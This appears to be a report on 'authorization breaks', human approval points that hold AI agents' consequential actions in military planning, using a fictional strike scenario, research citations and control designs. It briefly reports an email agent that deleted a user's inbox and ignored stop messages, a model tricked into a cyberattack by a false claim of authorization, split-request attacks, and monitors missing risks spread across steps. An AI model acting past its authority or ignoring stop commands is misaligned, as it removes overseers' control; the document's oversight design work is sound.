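# Authorization breaks in AI-enabled operational planning: enforced pauses before consequential actions

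## What an authorization break is and where it fits in planning

An authorization break is a point in an automated process where the software must stop until a person with the authority to approve its next action does so. Any system that can act on its own proposals could have one, including software that deletes files or makes payments. Authorization breaks matter most where a wrong action does serious, irreversible harm, so much of the discussion concerns military operations, where AI systems have begun to draft options that teams of officers used to prepare.

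Those officers do operational planning, the staff work that turns a commander's aims into options, tasks, schedules and orders for a campaign or operation. Knowing the order in which a staff works helps show where a stop might go.

### From mission to order

The 2020 edition of the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* lists seven planning steps in US joint doctrine, the guidance that the American armed services share. Planning starts when guidance arrives from above. The staff analyzes the mission to determine what the higher command wants and what else has to happen for that to succeed. It then develops several options, called courses of action, tests each one in a wargame, and compares the results. The staff writes the plan or order only after the commander approves one of these options. Units then prepare for and execute it while the headquarters assesses progress and adjusts.

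In practice the sequence is less neat. Staff return to earlier steps when problems turn up late, and in a crisis outside events determine the pace. But the commander's approval always comes between the options and the order. Traditional staffs didn't need to design a stop there, because one person had to write the order, another had to check it and a third had to pass it on. An automated process removes those people, so anyone who wants to keep the stop has to build it in.

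Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, match a software technique to each planning step. A language model extracts the stated and implied tasks from the higher headquarters' order. Other models combine imagery, speech and text into a map of the enemy, with solid lines for units that someone has observed and dashed lines for units whose position the software has estimated from enemy doctrine and terrain. The system then generates courses of action, simulates each against the enemy's most likely move, and scores them on probability of success, expected losses and reliability.

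This is a proposed design, and the three South Korean researchers concede that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature real systems are. They are also not quite consistent about the last step of planning. In one passage the software recommends a course of action and shows the commander its reasons, while in another it "autonomously carries out" the whole of planning, including the selection. An authorization break would keep recommending a course of action separate from selecting one.

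Some of this work has already moved to software. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college in which instructors set two students with AI agents against a traditional staff of 14 students on mission analysis. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a series of steps, so it can act as well as advise.) During the 2026 Iran war, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, used an AI tool to review a day's aircraft and cargo movements. The command's data chief told Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, that the tool produced a summary for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that once took four or five people hours. Another tool picked out the diplomatic cables likely to affect the command's work, such as those on overflight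 restrictions.

Faster summaries leave the old planning sequence intact, but agents could change the sequence itself. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) reports that a research team considering how agent-supported staffs would handle a Chinese campaign against Taiwan favored a model in which planning never finishes. People and agents on the staff keep revising a menu of options as new data arrive. If no plan is ever complete, there is no single moment for the commander to approve it, so approval has to attach to particular actions instead.

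### Agent Network

The most prominent current attempt to put agents into these steps is Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched on June 25, 2026. (This is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, which only Congress can formally rename.) The Department of War (2026) had announced the project in a strategy memorandum in January, giving its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The contractors include Lumbra, which supplies software for coordinating agents, and Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and control.

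In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". Perez, a reporter at the technology outlet MeriTalk, adds that the agents will recommend courses of action and speed up work that staffs now coordinate by hand, with people in "supervisory roles".

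These descriptions leave much open. Someone in charge of every decision presumably approves each action before it happens. A supervisor may do that too, or may monitor activity and step in when something looks wrong. The launch announcement describes no mechanism that would stop an agent from acting if the commander said nothing. The agents may only be able to display options, not issue orders, in which case no such mechanism would be needed. But an article in Small Wars Journal distinguishes decision-support systems, which give people information, from agents, which act inside the command process, and the memorandum's phrase about execution suggests that the department wants agents to do more than display options.

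*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Defense One, 2026) reports that offices across the department are starting to deploy their own agents, in addition to those from Agent Network. A defense intelligence security official from outside the program was enthusiastic about the opportunities but called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The office that leads Agent Network, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office, is now the Super Intelligence Office, and its head says existing programs will continue. An authorization process also requires someone to know who the authorized people are, but *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's website no longer names most of the officials in charge.

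### A fictional headquarters

Public accounts of real systems don't give enough detail here, so this example is invented. A headquarters uses agents that can do more than Agent Network's are known to do. At 06:10 an intelligence report arrives: a drone has filmed what looks like a missile launcher entering a warehouse district. Within a minute the agents have produced and ranked three options: keep watching, jam the launcher's communications, or strike. They have ranked the strike first and begun preparing for it.

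| Step | What happens | Can the headquarters undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Agents turn the report into three ranked courses of action | Yes. The staff can discard the list and start again |
| Supplies | An agent sends trucks with fuel and munitions to a forward airfield | Mostly. The trucks can turn back, but the hours are lost and another unit may go short |
| Aircraft | An agent moves two tankers and a surveillance aircraft inland from the coast | In part. They can fly back, but the coast went unwatched and the enemy may have reacted |
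| Draft order | An agent writes the strike order, with target, weapon and time | Yes, while it remains a draft |
| Sent order | An agent transmits the order to a squadron | Only briefly, if a cancellation reaches the crew before they release a weapon |
| Strike | The aircrew attack the warehouse | No |

The draft order and the sent order contain the same words. An agent sends the draft with one command to a communications system, which a person looking at the screen might hardly notice. The aircraft are a less obvious case. A tanker that flies inland and returns does no damage, but an opponent who saw it coming may have moved or fired the launcher. So a step can have irreversible effects even when it is mechanically easy to reverse.

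### What counts as a break

Suppose the headquarters puts an authorization break between drafting an order and sending it. The agent finishes the draft, presents it to the colonel who has the authority to approve strikes, and waits. The order goes out only if she approves it. It does not go out if she refuses, or if she hasn't answered because she is on the telephone, asleep or undecided. The defining feature of an authorization break is that it holds the action by default, so silence never counts as consent.

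Advice does not block any action. When the agents rank the strike above jamming, the colonel may follow the ranking, overrule it or leave it unread. That freedom is good, but the ranking does not prevent an agent that can send orders itself from doing so without her approval. Plenty of software that people describe as "keeping the commander in charge" only offers advice. Whether that is enough depends on whether the software has any power to act.

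A veto window reverses the default of an authorization break, so the action goes ahead unless someone objects. For example, a supply agent might announce that the trucks will leave in ten minutes unless the logistics officer objects. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, a standard reference from 2000, places this at level six of its ten-level scale, where the computer proceeds unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Both mechanisms put a notice in front of an officer and wait, but a veto window protects against a mistake only if the officer notices it, understands it and answers in time. If the officer is busy with something else, the trucks leave anyway. Under an authorization break, the same delay would keep the trucks in the yard even when they should have left, and a unit at the front could run out of fuel.

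An emergency stop comes later still and halts something already running. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls the user at its fourth level an "approver", whom the agent must consult before consequential actions. At the fifth level, the user is an "observer", who can read the activity logs and press an off switch but cannot otherwise intervene. The framework also lists what happens after somebody presses the switch as an open design problem. Stopping the trucks halfway may leave fuel tankers on an open road. For the strike, an emergency stop can help only until the crew releases the weapon.

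Software engineers also use some intermediate arrangements. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build systems around language models, describes approval before execution, which is an authorization break, and review after execution, in which a person inspects the result. It also describes agents that run freely until a risk signal halts them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes such a trigger as a formula. The agent must ask a person if its estimated probability of success is below a threshold, the action belongs to a set of irreversible actions, or the cost exceeds a limit on what the agent may spend alone.

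In the headquarters, the strike would trigger the condition on irreversible actions however confident the agents were. The tanker flight might meet none of the conditions, because it costs little, it is nominally reversible, and the agent's confidence is high. The confidence condition is also only as reliable as the estimate behind it, and an agent that has mistaken a crane for a launcher may report a high probability of success. A triggered stop is still an authorization break if the agent then waits for approval, but the formula does not guarantee that a stop will occur.

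### In the loop, on the loop

Much of the public debate uses the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" instead. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on software agents, defines them by when the person acts. A human *in* the loop approves every consequential action before it runs. A human *on* the loop monitors alerts or a dashboard and intervenes only in exceptional cases. When the human is out of the loop, the agent works alone with occasional guidance. In the terms above, "in the loop" means an authorization break before each consequential action, while "on the loop" means that the person has a veto window or an emergency stop, either of which works only if the person is paying attention.

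Few people apply the definitions that strictly. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October 2026 that all of its work with AI agents was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop". Ceder describes personnel watching agents perform routine tasks, and the agents' teams checking in with human teams daily. A daily check-in is real oversight, but it is closer to "on the loop" unless someone also approves each consequential action beforehand. A governance board in the command decides which tasks an agent may go on to do unsupervised. This is preauthorization, in which a class of actions is approved in advance and the individual actions no longer pause for approval.

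*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews in which nearly all practitioners described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to "on the loop" as confidence grows. One described learning to "incrementally release the human" in the energy industry. An interviewee in defense surveillance was an exception, because national law in that case requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, however capable the technology becomes. Human approval is already less consistent among software agents. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examined a public collection of agent workflows and found human approval in 36 percent of them, concentrated where the agent could destroy something, touch a live system, spend money or affect the outside world.

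"Authorization break" is not a settled term. Software writers mostly say "approval gate" (as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and *Externalization in LLM Agents*) or "human checkpoint". Writers on military policy are more likely to talk about time. In Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, Anisha Mohammed calls for "institutional friction": mandatory human review at key escalation thresholds, "structured delays" for high-risk decisions, and independent teams to challenge what the algorithms recommend. Mandatory review ends only when a person acts, but a delay can run out by itself, and the action then proceeds whether or not anybody has thought about it. A structured delay therefore counts as an authorization break only if it lasts until someone approves the action.

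### Holding the action, and judging it

Back in the headquarters, it is 06:12 and the strike order is waiting for the colonel. The stop is worth having only if the agent cannot send the order without her by any route, even when forty more proposals are queued behind it. The stop will come under considerable pressure for speed. Army leaders say their overarching goal for AI in command and control is "human decisions at machine speed", according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, and the January memorandum to the whole department that set up Agent Network includes the phrase "speed wins".

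A stop that always holds may still accomplish little. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe how a person can shift from decision-maker to supervisor while keeping every formal power. The software filters the information, ranks the options and frames the choice before anyone sees it, the tempo leaves little time to reflect, and people who have watched a system perform well gradually stop questioning it. They argue this without reporting an experiment, but the colonel's position fits their description well. She has a ranked list with the strike at the top, a map that already identifies the object as a launcher, and aircraft already on their way. Her signature would be enough for the software to proceed, but Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, refers to human judgment, which is a more demanding standard.

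Can the break hold the action back? And when the colonel lets the action through, has she exercised judgment, or only pressed the button?

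## Which actions should stop for approval, and at what stage

An authorization break can work as designed and still be in the wrong place. The colonel's break comes between drafting the order and sending it, so it holds the strike for her approval but not the steps that led up to it. By the time she reads the order, agents have already moved trucks and aircraft and chosen which three options she would hear about. But if every one of those steps had waited for an officer, the headquarters would have lost most of the speed it wanted the agents for, so someone has to decide which steps are worth the delay.

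### Severity, reversibility and doubt

Developers of software agents usually first consider how much damage a wrong action would do and whether it could be undone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by both criteria. A list of prohibitions blocks the most dangerous actions, and a list of permissions lets low-risk ones proceed without approval. Every other action stops and goes to a person for approval. One advantage of this default is that it also covers actions the designers didn't anticipate.

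An action can be severe without destroying anything. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which sets out a scale for grading the harm that tool-using agents do, also considers whether the effect reaches beyond the user's own files and whether the action gives someone else lasting access. If an agent gave a contractor's software access to the headquarters' target list, it would damage nothing, and an officer could withdraw the access with a click, but nobody could recall the copies the contractor already had.

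Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls reversibility the most important criterion, because an error does less harm if the action can be undone. How quickly someone can undo it also matters, since recalling fuel trucks sent elsewhere doesn't help a unit that has already run out.

An action may also need to stop because the proposal itself could be wrong. The agent's confidence can't rule that out, since it may be confident even when it has mistaken a crane for a launcher. Ghanem, who writes about AI systems that build, defend and attack software, relies on two things an outsider can check. The first is whether anyone can test the agent's work by a method that doesn't share its mistakes. A second vision model trained on the same imagery would probably make the same mistake, but a radio intercept or a patrol might reveal it. The second is whether an opponent could have shaped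 what the agent saw.

Ghanem combines these criteria into a rule for how much freedom an agent may have. If an action is severe or hard to reverse, a person should approve it each time, provided there is time for an informed review. If it is severe and nobody can independently check the agent's work, the agent should only inform, and a person should both decide and act. Ghanem wrote the rule for computer security, but it can also be applied to the headquarters' strike order. The strike is severe, the identification rests on one drone film, and the enemy has good reason to park a decoy in a warehouse district. Under Ghanem's rule, the agent shouldn't be able to send that order, even with approval, and someone on the colonel's staff should send it instead.

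The draft order needs no break. Moving the aircraft is harder to classify, and two competent officers might well disagree about whether it should require approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that people who review agents' actions disagree about which are risky.

### Steps that add up

The aircraft are hard to classify partly because the danger also depends on the other steps. An officer reviewing the trucks, the tankers, the surveillance aircraft and the draft order separately might approve all four. Together, they strip the coast of surveillance, fill a forward airfield with munitions, give an opponent good reason to expect an attack, and make the strike embarrassing to cancel.

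Researchers who study the safety of software agents have found the same problem. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes attackers who split a harmful goal into requests that each look plausible, so the intent is visible only across the whole interaction. In some cases, the early requests only define the pieces of a destructive command that runs later. *HINTBench* (2026) contains test cases with no attacker, in which the user's instructions are innocent and the tools work properly, but the agent still makes a wrong payment or destroys something. The fault may lie in one step or in several.

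Automated monitors have trouble with such cases. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for checking long agent runs, reports that most of the dangers the method missed lay in the connections between steps, and that these included irreversible, high-stakes actions. Many of its false alarms came from words such as "disarm" in harmless contexts. A monitor with those weaknesses might flag the word "strike" in a training schedule but fail to flag the tankers.

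Checking the last step carefully doesn't solve this. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) considers a system that accepts or rejects an agent's work using only a score for the final answer. It proves that keeping visible errors in accepted answers below a limit does not keep failures of the whole sequence below that limit, unless earlier failures show up in the final score. The strike order might have the correct format, a suitable weapon and a sensible time, but the target identified as a launcher could be a crane. Small error rates also accumulate. If ten steps are each 98 percent reliable and fail independently, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one is wrong.

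Most products are poorly set up for this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed systems that pause for approval and found that most ask about one command or one call to an outside service at a time. IsolateGPT, a research system, instead bundles related actions into one decision, and the coding agent Devin shows users a plan that they can comment on or change before work begins.

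Another approach is to require approval based on the combined effect of the agents' actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design that has fixed review points but also lets the coordinating software start a review while agents are running, for example when costs accumulate or the pattern across several agents looks unusual. The headquarters could let agents move aircraft freely until the moves together would leave a sector without surveillance or commit more than a third of the tankers to one option. The next move would then wait for an officer's approval, even if it looked trivial by itself.

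### Whether a review is worth its cost

These criteria help to identify candidates for a break, but they don't tell anyone whether stopping is worthwhile. A simple test weighs the harm that a review prevents against the good it gets in the way of. Review is worthwhile when

p·d·H > D + (1 − p)·f·B

Here p is the chance that the proposal is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, and H is the harm averted by catching it. D is the loss caused by the delay, whether the proposal is good or bad. f is the chance that the reviewer rejects a good proposal, and B is the benefit lost as a result.

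The numbers in this example are illustrative and in arbitrary units. Two proposals in a hundred are wrong (p = 0.02), and a wrong one does 1,000 units of harm. The delay from review does 2 units of harm. The reviewer also rejects one good proposal in twenty (f = 0.05), losing 20 units each time. If the reviewer catches half of the wrong proposals, the left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 and the right side is 2 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 20 = 2.98, so review prevents more harm than it causes. If the reviewer catches only one in ten, the left side falls to 2 and review causes more harm than it prevents. The break-even point is a detection rate of about 15 percent.

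The inequality only compares acting with and without review, so even when the test fails, not acting may be better than letting the agent act alone. With these numbers, an unreviewed action brings an average benefit of 19.6 (0.98 × 20) and an average harm of 20 (0.02 × 1,000), a net loss of 0.4. With the weak reviewer, the loss grows to 1.38 per proposal. With the better reviewer, there is a gain of 6.62. So if the only available reviewer catches one error in ten, the headquarters should improve the review or stop letting agents take this kind of action.

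The test is most sensitive to the quantities that people know least about. Suppose the error rate p could be either 0.5 percent or 5 percent, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. Review then loses about half a unit per proposal if p is 0.5 percent and gains about 22 units if p is 5 percent. For severe actions, uncertainty about the error rate is therefore usually a reason to stop, provided that the reviewer is reasonably good at catching errors. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reviewers catch errors, and this report covers those studies later.

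*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a related calculation for what share of an agent's actions a person should review. The average cost per action is c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa), where a is the share of actions that go ahead without review, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β is the rate at which errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next.

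If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review everything when the average harm, h, is larger than the burden of a review, c, and nothing when it is smaller. If errors do spread, it can be best to review some actions even when h is smaller than c. In the book's example, where h is a third of c, the best policy reviews about a fifth of the actions. But this formula assumes that every review is perfect. In the example above, where h is 20 and c is 2, it would lead to reviewing everything even if the reviewer caught almost nothing.

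Neither calculation can determine how to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. A force may also require a human decision for reasons of law or responsibility, regardless of the results.

### Approval that comes too late

The inequality takes the proposal as given. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, thinks much of the damage happens before there is a proposal to review. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), he uses the title phrase for a pattern in which software determines which options reach the commander, so that "what it filters out disappears".

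Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the other targets never appear on the screen. Talbert's historical example is from 2003, when American Patriot missile crews trusted automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. The example is only a partial match, as he acknowledges, because the crews had the contrary evidence.

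A training exercise that Talbert took part in comes closer. An AI system was watching a hotel's surveillance feeds for members of the opposing team, one of whom left by a side exit, head down and in a simple disguise. The system ranked that feed below others where it had more confident matches. After another sensor suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognized an uneven gait. This worked because the original footage was still there and something had prompted the analyst to look. A colonel who is given only three ranked options can't review what the agents discarded and has nothing to prompt a check.

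Errors in the underlying data can be just as hard to see at the end. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) discusses the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, which killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. The paper cites reports that intelligence staff knew the target database was out of date on Minab and had raised concerns years earlier. A former analyst said records went years without review, although an internal rule required staff to revalidate targets every three to five years.

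If that account is right, an officer who checked the final strike against the database could have found that everything matched. A much earlier break would have been better. Software could have kept any target with an overdue record off the list until an analyst renewed the record. The existing rule called for a review, but people could apparently keep using the record without one.

A whole team can inherit a mistake from the first draft of a plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system called Donovan for a plan. The plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources. When the players noticed the problem half an hour into the game, one of them still deferred to the software, saying "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call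 this evidence anecdotal, and Donovan was running GPT-4o, which is now a very old model. A newer model might have produced a better plan, but the players' reluctance to drop a bad plan is a separate problem.

There is also good evidence on the other side. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting a spreading wildfire. An AI agent scored every burning tile on the map, and players could act only on tiles whose scores were close enough to the best. The researchers varied the cutoff, from allowing only one tile to allowing all of them. People with a suitably narrowed choice did about 30 percent better than people playing without help, and over 2 percent better than the AI agent playing alone.

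So filtering can improve decisions, but the game kept score, which let the researchers tune the filter over thousands of rounds. A headquarters choosing between a strike and more surveillance gets no such feedback. The players could also still see the tiles they weren't allowed to choose, because the software only faded them, whereas Talbert is concerned about options that disappear entirely. He would still let software prioritize, but he wants military doctrine to require that systems show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or their own uncertainty at certain decisions, even if this slows the decision. He makes an exception for missile defense and similar cases, where survival depends on seconds.

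### Deciding in advance

*Designing Lethal Decisions* (Santoro, 2026), an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's mistakes in combat.

Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. The van may be carrying explosives or a family, and the soldiers have to judge which from its movements, its timing and how far it departs from local habits. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue. Either way, somebody has to decide how many missed threats to accept to avoid killing innocent people. Santoro wants commanders and lawyers to settle that trade-off before deployment, and operators to watch for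 signs that the whole system is going wrong.

One could reply that combat is too varied for anyone to settle in advance. Santoro answers that a situation too strange for a model with extensive data will probably defeat a tired operator as well. That is fair under his stated condition that the operator knows only what the system knows, but this condition often won't hold. The colonel could telephone a unit near the warehouse, or remember that a construction firm moved in last month. Santoro's alternative also has a problem with irreversible actions, because an operator who watches for a pattern of bad strikes can find one only after several have happened.

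In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense in May 2026, Annett and Giordano propose a method they call Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. Engineers translate the commander's intent into constraints and numerical weights in the software that shape everything the agents do. The mathematics comes from signal processing. A function A(f) represents the agents' possible behavior, where f is how often or how quickly a given kind of behavior changes. Low frequencies represent what should stay fixed during the operation, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick adjustments to local conditions. A weighting function W(f) preserves the low frequencies and turns the high ones up or down as conditions change. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives S(f), the system's actual behavior.

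In the headquarters, a strong weight on watching the coast would have counted against sending the surveillance aircraft inland, before any officer had seen a proposal. The colonel's break comes too late to do that. But the essay doesn't explain how to measure the frequency of a decision or turn a wish such as "don't provoke the neighbors" into a number, and it reports no trial. Weights also suit some actions better than others. An agent can respond to a lower weight by sending one tanker instead of two, but a strike order is either sent or not. For that, the system needs a constraint that blocks the order or a person who approves it.

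Annett and Giordano's position on stopping for approval has shifted. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) called for immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets, and accepted some delay in return for better judgment. In April 2026, they still listed "mandatory human-in-the-loop checkpoints" at escalation thresholds among SYNTHComm's mechanisms. Yet their May essay argues against halting the process for human input, because a halt slows the AI and leaves the person with only a narrow set of options. They don't explain the change. A checkpoint early in planning, when many options are still open, would address the objection about narrow options but not the one about speed. *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) has since defined roles for commanders, staffs and AI at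 each stage of the Army's planning process.

Preauthorization, the approval of a whole class of actions, is an older and simpler way of deciding in advance. Ghanem calls the limits on such a class an "action envelope" and would include an action only if the organization can reverse it soon enough. For example, a security agent might block a suspicious internet address at once if the block expires automatically. An action outside the envelope needs approval, and if it can't wait for approval, the agent may not take it. Only people may change the envelope. The headquarters could preauthorize up to six supply trucks on approved roads, as long as every forward unit keeps two days of fuel.

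*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a much fuller document, called an advance control directive, for machines that will act when nobody can reach them or keep up with them. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. A military directive would describe the machine, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what.

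The commander would write the directive with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators after many hours of simulation. The simulations would slow down a cyber defense system that reacts in milliseconds until they could follow each decision, and speed up an undersea patrol that takes weeks. Once deployed, the machine would compare what it detects with the scenarios in the directive and act within the directive's limits. Devitt takes no position on which weapons should have this freedom, but thinks any justified use of an autonomous weapon ought to have such a directive.

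Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. Ample evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and conversations beforehand can't cover every combination of illness and treatment. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt asks, for example, whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat full of its own country's citizens if doing so would reveal its position. A directive would cover that case only if someone had anticipated it. Machines have one advantage over patients, because engineers can confine them to a small set of functions where planners understand the possibilities fairly well.

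### A break at each end

Early limits fail when something unforeseen happens, and a late break can't bring back an option the commander was never shown. It therefore makes sense to use both, with one break when the commander chooses among options and another just before the irreversible step.

Experience at US Forces Japan suggests how to run the earlier pause. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes how planners there used language models to define the headquarters' purpose, a hard question because it combines military readiness, alliance management and diplomacy. The models produced a series of tidy frameworks, each of which failed in a different place, usually by making one role subordinate to another. Because each new framework took so little effort, the planners could make several, find where each failed and take those problems to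 the commander. He decided to keep three separate roles with their own priorities. Denzel worries that a single polished plan would have hidden the need for that decision.

A commander at this stage should therefore see several options, where each one fails, and what the agents discarded. That still won't reveal everything. In another War College exercise that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, students worked out a response to a Chinese cyberattack without considering Taiwan. Taiwan was also missing from the AI system's output, and the facilitator noticed the omission. It would help if someone sketched the options before looking at the software's list.

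If agents keep revising the options and planning never finishes, the early break can come at the first step that commits resources to one of them. For the suspected launcher, the whole arrangement might look like this:

| Point in the process | Control | What the officer should see |
|---|---|---|
| Target record | Break if the record is overdue for review | The age and source of each entry |
| Choice of option | Break until the commander chooses | Several options, their weak points and what the agents discarded |
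| Trucks and aircraft | Preauthorization, with a break if the combined moves pass a limit | A running total of what the moves have committed and left uncovered |
| Sending the strike order | Break until the colonel approves, after which a member of staff sends it | What has changed since the choice, and evidence from another source |

Where staffing allows, Talbert would also have one person find the target and another authorize the strike. He admits that this takes people and time that a small unit may not have.

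Two breaks also cause two delays, and the second break has fewer mistakes left to catch. With the illustrative numbers, if the first reviewer catches half of the wrong proposals, the chance of error among those that pass falls from 2 percent to about 1.1 percent. If a second reviewer catches half of the remaining errors, the second break has a benefit of about 5.3 and a cost of 2.99, so it is still worthwhile.

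A second review helps only if the reviewers miss different errors. Ghanem gives a formula for a builder who makes mistakes and a checker who misses some of them. The chance that a mistake gets through is E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t), where b is the chance of a mistake in a given case, t is the chance that the checker misses it, and the covariance measures how far the two have trouble with the same cases. Similarly, if two reviewers each miss half of the errors independently, a quarter get through both. If they miss the same half, half get through and the second review only adds delay. A colonel who checks the same map the commander used, with the same label on the warehouse, is likely to miss the same error, so waiting briefly for a patrol's report could be more useful than studying the map at length.

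## How a system is made to wait for approval

A break before a consequential step is useless if the agent can take the step anyway. The easiest way to make an agent wait is to tell it to, but this sometimes fails. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, used OpenClaw, software that runs agents on the user's own computer, to go through her email. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Goldman (2026), a reporter at Fortune, writes that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of the conversation, and the condensed record left out her instruction. The agent started deleting emails and continued after several messages telling it to stop. Yue ran to the computer to halt it, but she lost the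 whole inbox.

Yue's instruction was text in the agent's memory, and the agent's account still had permission to delete messages after that text was lost. If the account had only been allowed to read and label messages, the agent's attempt to delete them would have failed with an error message. A better model would presumably lose such an instruction less often, but a headquarters can't rely on that for a strike order, because a single lapse could send the order out without approval.

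*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) gives another reason for keeping the approval rule outside the model. A commercial supplier can update the model, and even a beneficial update may change what it recommends or refuses to do. Wei and Shu want the state to own the software that contains the approval rules. They also want models to produce recommendations that no other system can execute as commands, which they call "non-self-execution". The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment.

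An agent's power to act depends on credentials, such as the cryptographic keys that a communications system requires before it transmits an order. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the agent has no credentials for consequential actions. A separate program holds them and can use them only with a current permission for the specific action. In the fictional headquarters, this is called the release program. The agent can write a strike order and submit it to the release program, but has no means of sending it to the squadron.

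### Oktenli's three properties

US policy requires human judgment over the use of force. In a June 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of authority in autonomous systems, points out that the policy provides no mechanism to make a machine wait for that judgment. He sets out three properties for such a mechanism.

Oktenli would enforce permission outside the model, at the point of action. A model's own restraint depends on how it interprets the situation, and in 2025 attackers got a model to carry out most of a cyberattack by convincing it that the task was authorized. The release program avoids this weakness because it checks for a valid approval, regardless of the agent's reasons. He would keep the model's own safeguards as a first layer and strengthen the outer check with hardware that the AI system doesn't control.

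He would also have the system pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action, and abort if no approval arrives. Without such a pause, a fast system can finish acting before anyone can intervene, leaving the commander responsible for a decision that nobody made. The deadline also prevents late approval of an order based on old information. But a colonel who sees a countdown may rush to approve an order before it expires, so it should be easy for her to have the agent resubmit it with current information.

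An agent's authority should depend on what the action would affect. An agent might collect more sensor data or change position without approval. A loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, would need a person's explicit approval to attack near protected civilian infrastructure. The system should also refer the decision to a person when its inputs seem less reliable, or when the proposed action doesn't match its own assessment. An operator would then have to track four outcomes: act, hand over to a person, hold, or abort.

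This variable authority only partly solves the problem of harmless-looking steps that add up to serious harm, though Oktenli presents it as the answer. The trucks, the tankers and the surveillance aircraft touch nothing critical, so each move could pass. The software also has to track the whole sequence. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) gives the example of an agent that can send a message outside the organization early in a session but loses that permission after reading confidential material. Tallam also wants responses between allowing and denying, such as narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the proposed action, or deferring it until some condition holds. In the headquarters, the software might release one tanker when the agent asked for two.

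### The strike order on hold

Under Ghanem's rule for severe actions that nobody can independently check, a member of staff should send the strike order, not the agent. That person has to go through the release program too, because an order can become wrong while it waits. Suppose the order reaches the program at 06:12:

| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 06:12 | Proposal | The agent submits an order with the target, its location, the weapon, the time of attack and the version of the plan |
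| 06:12 | Classification | The release program finds strikes on its list of irreversible actions that need a colonel's approval |
| 06:12 | Suspension | The program stores the order as pending until 06:30. The agent turns to other work |
| 06:13 | Display | The colonel sees the complete order, the age of the drone film and any changes since the commander chose to strike |
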